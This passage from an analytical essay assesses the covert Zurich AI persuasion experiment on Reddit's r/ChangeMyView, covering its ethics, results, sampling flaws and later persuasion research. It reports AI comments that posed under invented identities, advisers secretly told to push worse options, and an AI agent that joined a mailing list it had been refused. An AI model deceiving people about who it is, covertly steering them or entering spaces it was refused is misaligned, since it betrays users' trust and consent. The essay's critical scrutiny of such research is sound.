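The decision not to publish mostly prevented scrutiny. The Atlantic called it "its own sort of shame" that nobody would probably ever fully assess the accuracy of the results. Journal reviewers could have asked for the data, the missing description of the invented identities and an explanation of the excluded posts. The archive Reddit released does not record which condition produced which comment, so it cannot replace such a review. The researchers could have let independent experts check the data without publishing a paper. That would have earned the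 researchers little credit but given the public a more reliable result. Their promise to end all use of the dataset seems to rule this out. Sprumont called the project's scientific quality "more than dubious" and added that bad science is bad ethics, so he would probably consider the loss small.

Researchers have retracted a much less intrusive study of Reddit users. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* describes a British team that collected and anonymized posts from r/schizophrenia without asking the moderators, whose rules required approval. The team published its paper in June 2024 and later retracted it after complaints, although it had only read what people wrote. One of CMV's moderators made the same distinction, telling Retraction Watch that the Zurich team had been "actively manipulating members" and not just observing data.

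### Alternatives and their limits

The simplest alternative was to ask the moderators first. They would have refused this study. With permission for a different one, researchers can measure which human arguments earn deltas, and perhaps how posters respond to comments labeled as AI-written, but neither measurement would show how well a hidden AI persuades.

A reader of Retraction Watch proposed a way around this, based on the philosopher Sissela Bok's discussion of secret war plans. A society can agree to keep war plans secret without knowing any particular plan. Similarly, researchers could have asked CMV's members whether they would accept some deceptive posts at an unspecified time. This would have come closest to the original design, though members might have become more suspicious after agreeing. The reader expected most of them to refuse. The principle came up again in October 2026,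 when, Kettemann's *Klopft ein KI-Agent an die Tür* reports, an AI agent that openly identified itself as one was found to have joined the Association of Internet Researchers' mailing list after the association had refused it.

The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested the persuasiveness of its models on a downloaded copy of CMV. With a copy, researchers can compare an AI's argument with human replies to the same post, including replies that earned deltas, without exposing anyone on the forum to fake comments. But someone other than the original poster has to judge the argument, and that person may never have held the view in question. Such a test can show how persuasive an argument looks, but not whether it would have changed the original poster's mind.

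The scandal may also reduce academics' access to platforms and participants. Gilbert, Michael Zimmer and Nathan Matias called the experiment unethical without qualification in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025), a statement for the Coalition for Independent Technology Research. They also warned that companies use ethics failures as an excuse to restrict research in the public interest. They say companies did this after the Facebook study and the Cambridge Analytica scandal, while continuing to experiment on their own users. In *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?*, Goel (2025) also worries about the public's willingness to take part, and writes that researchers who want to do ethical work online now sense that "the well may be poisoned".

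The measures Reddit has announced since the case target automated accounts rather than academic research, so the coalition's fear has not visibly come true there. The coalition thought it likely that companies were running many more unethical AI experiments with even less oversight. It therefore asked for laws requiring companies to disclose their experiments on the public, as well as vigilance from review boards and journals.

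## What the results are worth in the light of later research

The draft paper *Can AI Change Your View?* reports that all three kinds of AI comment earned deltas much more often than human comments did. The table gives each persuasive rate with its 95 percent confidence interval, which shows roughly how far chance could have moved the rate.

| Condition | Persuasive rate | 95% interval | Percentile among all users | Percentile among experts |
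|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalization | 0.18 | 0.13 to 0.25 | 99th | 98th |
| Generic | 0.17 | 0.12 to 0.23 | 98th | 96th |
| Community Aligned | 0.09 | 0.05 to 0.14 | 88th | 75th |
| Human baseline | 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.03 | | |

The percentiles rank each condition against individual CMV users with at least 30 comments in the year before the experiment. Experts are the users in that group who had earned at least 30 deltas before that year began.

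The researchers summarize the rates as three to six times the human baseline and conclude that LLMs surpassed "all previously known benchmarks of human persuasiveness". Their own ranking does not support that conclusion, because roughly one expert in fifty did better than Personalization. They also write that Personalization came close to thresholds that experts associate with existential risks from AI, but deltas from one forum are weak evidence for such a claim.

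Personalization and Generic are statistically indistinguishable. Their unrounded rates, 0.180 and 0.168, differ by about two deltas if each group had about 160 posts, and chance could easily produce a difference several times larger. Profiling users therefore brought no measurable gain, although a moderate one could have gone undetected in groups this small. Community Aligned did worse than both, which is a little surprising for a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. But it was also the only condition that used a single model instead of choosing among replies from three, so its low rate may have had little to do with the forum's style.

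### The missing posts

The biggest weakness in these figures is the exclusion of deleted posts, which cut the sample from the 1,061 posts on which the AI commented to 478. The researchers give neither the group sizes nor the number of deltas. If the three groups were equal, each had about 159 posts, which fits the width of the reported intervals. At the reported rates, Personalization would have earned about 29 deltas, Generic 27 and Community Aligned 14, for a total of about 70, or 15 percent of the analyzed posts. If none of the 583 deleted posts earned a delta, the rate across all 1,061 posts would be only 6.6 percent.

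The Decoder reported 137 deltas and 1,783 comments for the whole experiment, a rate of 7.7 percent, which is closer to the lower figure. The delta count is plausible, since it averages about 10.5 for each of the 13 accounts, and Jaidka and Ahmed cite public reports of 6 to 12 per account. These totals are only a rough check, because they cover more comments than the draft does and may follow different counting rules.

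Deletion was probably related to persuasion, so excluding deleted posts could bias the measured persuasion rate, though the direction is uncertain. The rate would be too high if many of the deleted posts came from people who never answered their challengers and so never gave a delta. It would be too low if many came from people who had conceded in public and then deleted their posts out of embarrassment.

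Deletions may also affect the human baseline, since the researchers do not say whether they excluded deleted posts from it. If they did, both rates may be too high and the ratio between them about right. If they did not, the fairer comparison is between 6.6 or 7.7 percent for the AI and 2.7 percent for people, which would make the AI roughly two and a half to three times as successful. The AI's rate is higher in either case, but its rank among experts is less certain. Community Aligned's 9 percent only reached the 75th percentile, so if the experts' rates include deleted posts, an overall AI rate of 7 or 8 percent would be lower than the rates of at least a quarter of them.

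### Other limits of the persuasive rate

The researchers compared AI comments that had each ranked first among 16 candidates with a baseline of every human root-level comment, including hasty ones. The median AI comment in the released archive is 226 words long. The researchers report that the results held when they accounted for how soon each comment appeared, since an early reply may get more attention, and that the results were consistent across topics and readability levels, but they give no figures for these checks.

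A delta shows that someone publicly acknowledged a change of view soon after reading the argument. The change may have been small, and some posters may give a delta partly out of courtesy. The researchers report no follow-up, so nobody knows how many posters still held their new view a month later.

The rate also does not distinguish persuasion from deception. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, separates persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which avoids that process by deceiving them. On CMV, a delta for an invented life story, which posters had no way to check, counted the same as a delta for a sound argument they could examine.

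Some baseline comments may also have been AI-written despite the forum's ban. These would have raised the baseline if they were as effective as the researchers' comments, or lowered it if they were mostly spam. Jaidka and Ahmed note that CMV members also asked whether the researchers could verify that the accounts they were persuading belonged to people. The absence of complaints about AI does not show that AI was absent, given that 21 accounts were shadowbanned and that MacGregor recognized one account as a bot but did not report it.

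### The released comments

Jaidka and Ahmed's analysis of the 1,532 released comments is the best evidence of what the AI wrote. They used an LLM, Llama 3.3 70B, to label identity claims, appeals to authority, agreement and disagreement, and eight kinds of biased reasoning. Two people checked 400 of the reasoning labels and agreed with them about 95 percent of the time. Jaidka and Ahmed call this figure an upper bound because they had used the same examples to improve the model's instructions.

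They found identity claims in 42.9 percent of comments and references to outside sources, such as laws or studies, in 74.8 percent. In 43.8 percent, the AI used a vivid or memorable case as evidence of how common something is. They did not check whether the sources were real or whether the AI described them correctly.

Jaidka and Ahmed also compared the AI comments with human counterarguments on CMV. Most of the human counterarguments contained no appeal to authority, and those that did were more likely to draw on personal experience than on an outside source. People agreed and disagreed about equally often, whereas the AI disagreed with something in 93.3 percent of its comments. They conclude that the AI "inverted" the human pattern on every dimension.

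That conclusion is too strong for the comparison behind it. The human figures come from earlier studies, not from the discussions the AI joined, and Jaidka and Ahmed name a comparison within the same threads as a priority for future work. A root-level comment has to challenge the original post, so near-universal disagreement is unsurprising. A 226-word comment also has more room for both a citation and an anecdote than a two-line reply. There is no human comparison for biased reasoning, and people also argue from vivid cases.

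The archive lacks condition labels, so it cannot show which tactics worked, and Jaidka and Ahmed analyzed the text, not the deltas. Even a count of deltas by tactic would be hard to interpret, because the AI probably claimed identities more often on some subjects than on others, and posters may also be easier to persuade on some subjects.

### Later experiments

Later studies offer a better test of several of the researchers' claims. Salvi and colleagues published a randomized trial of personalized AI debaters in 2025. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) is a large study of what makes AI persuasive, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* compares AI with skilled people. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Kalla tested a chatbot that concealed its aim.

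| Study | Design | Consent | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | Debates with a person or an LLM, with or without personalization | Recruited participants | The personalized LLM changed views more than people did; the advantage shrank without personalization |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | UK adults talked with an LLM for 2 to 10 turns or read a static message | Paid crowdworkers | Conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a static message |
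| *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* | 18,978 text conversations with an AI or a person | Informed consent, without knowing whether the partner was an AI | AI beat every group of human persuaders |
| Kalla | 3,160 people used a chatbot in an eight-week field experiment | Not stated in the abstract | Covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, one open conversation by 0.36 |

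Kalla's participants must have known that they were in a study, since the experimenters knew their earlier views and assigned them a chatbot. It is unclear whether the participants agreed beforehand that the chatbot might try to influence them, or whether anyone told them afterwards. Kalla's study therefore cannot yet serve as a model for testing covert persuasion with consent.

### AI against people

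*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* provides the strongest support for the draft's main claim. Participants rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation. AI moved them 8.2 points further than laypeople did, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, who had chosen the issues and prepared for them. No individual layperson or debater had a higher estimated effect than the AI average.

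Later research gives less support for the size of the advantage. The closest equivalent to a delta in that study is a participant who started out opposed to a policy and ended up supporting it. AI achieved this in 48 percent of cases and the various groups of people in 24 to 34 percent, so AI was at most twice as successful, even though the models were much newer than those on CMV. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a meta-analysis of seven studies from 2023 to 2025 that found AI about as persuasive as people on average, with widely varying results. A ratio of three to six for 2024 models looks high beside these figures. The fact that the average CMV comment is easy to beat probably explains much of the difference, though a share of deltas and a shift on a survey scale are different measures.

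The experimenters found that AI's advantage came largely from the amount of information it could deliver. When they limited it to human typing speed and about 55 words per message, it only tied with coached elite debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted how persuasive it was, and inaccurate claims seemed to persuade about as well as accurate ones. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conversations about conspiracy theories, supports this explanation. Its experimenters varied the AI's instructions in several ways, and the AI's effect clearly fell only when they told it to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument.

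Long comments full of outside references may therefore have earned many of the CMV deltas without help from invented identities, which would make the deception look even less necessary.

The CMV accounts also made little use of conversation. The archive's 1,532 comments are spread over 1,515 discussions, so the accounts almost never posted twice in the same one. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found conversation more persuasive than static messages, so an AI that had answered the posters' objections might have earned more deltas.

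### Personalization and secrecy

Evidence on personalization is mixed. According to Jaidka and Ahmed's summary, Salvi and colleagues found that it gave an LLM a clearer advantage over human debaters. Argyle (2025) used LLMs to vary political arguments while keeping tone, style and format consistent. All versions changed attitudes, but tailored messages and conversations did little better than a single generic message. The result for conversation conflicts with the larger British study, so format and topic may matter a good deal.

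The CMV result fits Argyle's better than Salvi's. The draft gives no reason to think that its profiles helped, but this is weak evidence against personalization in general because the profiles were an LLM's guesses and could be incomplete. Better profiles might have helped more.

Secrecy may have mattered less than the researchers assumed when they ruled out consent. In *Just the Facts*, telling participants that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* cites research in which labeling messages as AI-generated did not reduce their persuasiveness either. People in these studies knew they were in a study, so the findings don't fully rebut the researchers' case for secrecy. But they make it less likely that a more open experiment would have produced worthless results.

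### From CMV to public opinion

The researchers warned in the draft that malicious actors could use LLMs to sway public opinion or interfere in elections, but their data cover only people who had asked for counterarguments.

Later work suggests that most of the effect of such exchanges fades. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, between 36 and 42 percent of the immediate effect remained after a month. In the experiment that compared AI with expert humans, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after 5 to 10 months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. If the changes of view that earned deltas on CMV faded at a similar rate, many had largely reversed by the end of 2025.

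Kalla's result challenges the warning most directly. For eight weeks, a chatbot argued against each participant's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The effect was equivalent to about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question, compared with 21 points for one openly persuasive conversation. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a political argument.

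This does not contradict the CMV rates, because the two experiments hid different things. Kalla's participants knew they were using a chatbot but not that it was trying to change their minds. On CMV, everyone could see that commenters were trying to persuade, and the researchers hid only who was commenting. A CMV post also guarantees that the topic comes up. In that respect CMV is more like Kalla's open conversation than the covert one, and the covert effect may be small partly because people rarely discuss economic policy with a chatbot.

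An AI's hidden aims can have large effects when people ask it for help with a decision. Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues tested this in an experiment described in Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026). Their 233 participants consulted AI advisers about choices such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend. Advisers secretly instructed to promote a worse option raised the odds that a participant would prefer it roughly five- to eightfold. Most participants still called these advisers helpful. People probably have weaker prior views about fitness trackers than about economic policy, and participants were asking for advice on the same choice the AI was instructed to influence.

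Tadepalli argues that there is still no evidence of AI persuasion working in the real world, even though persuasive models are available to every campaign and intelligence agency. The CMV experiment could have been a partial counterexample if anyone outside the team had been able to check its data. Even then, it would have covered only people who replied, and a propagandist would probably care more about the many who read a discussion without posting. The researchers' only published evidence of how those readers reacted is the accounts' total of more than 10,000 points of comment karma, Reddit's measure of reputation, which shows that the comments were popular but not that they changed anyone's mind.
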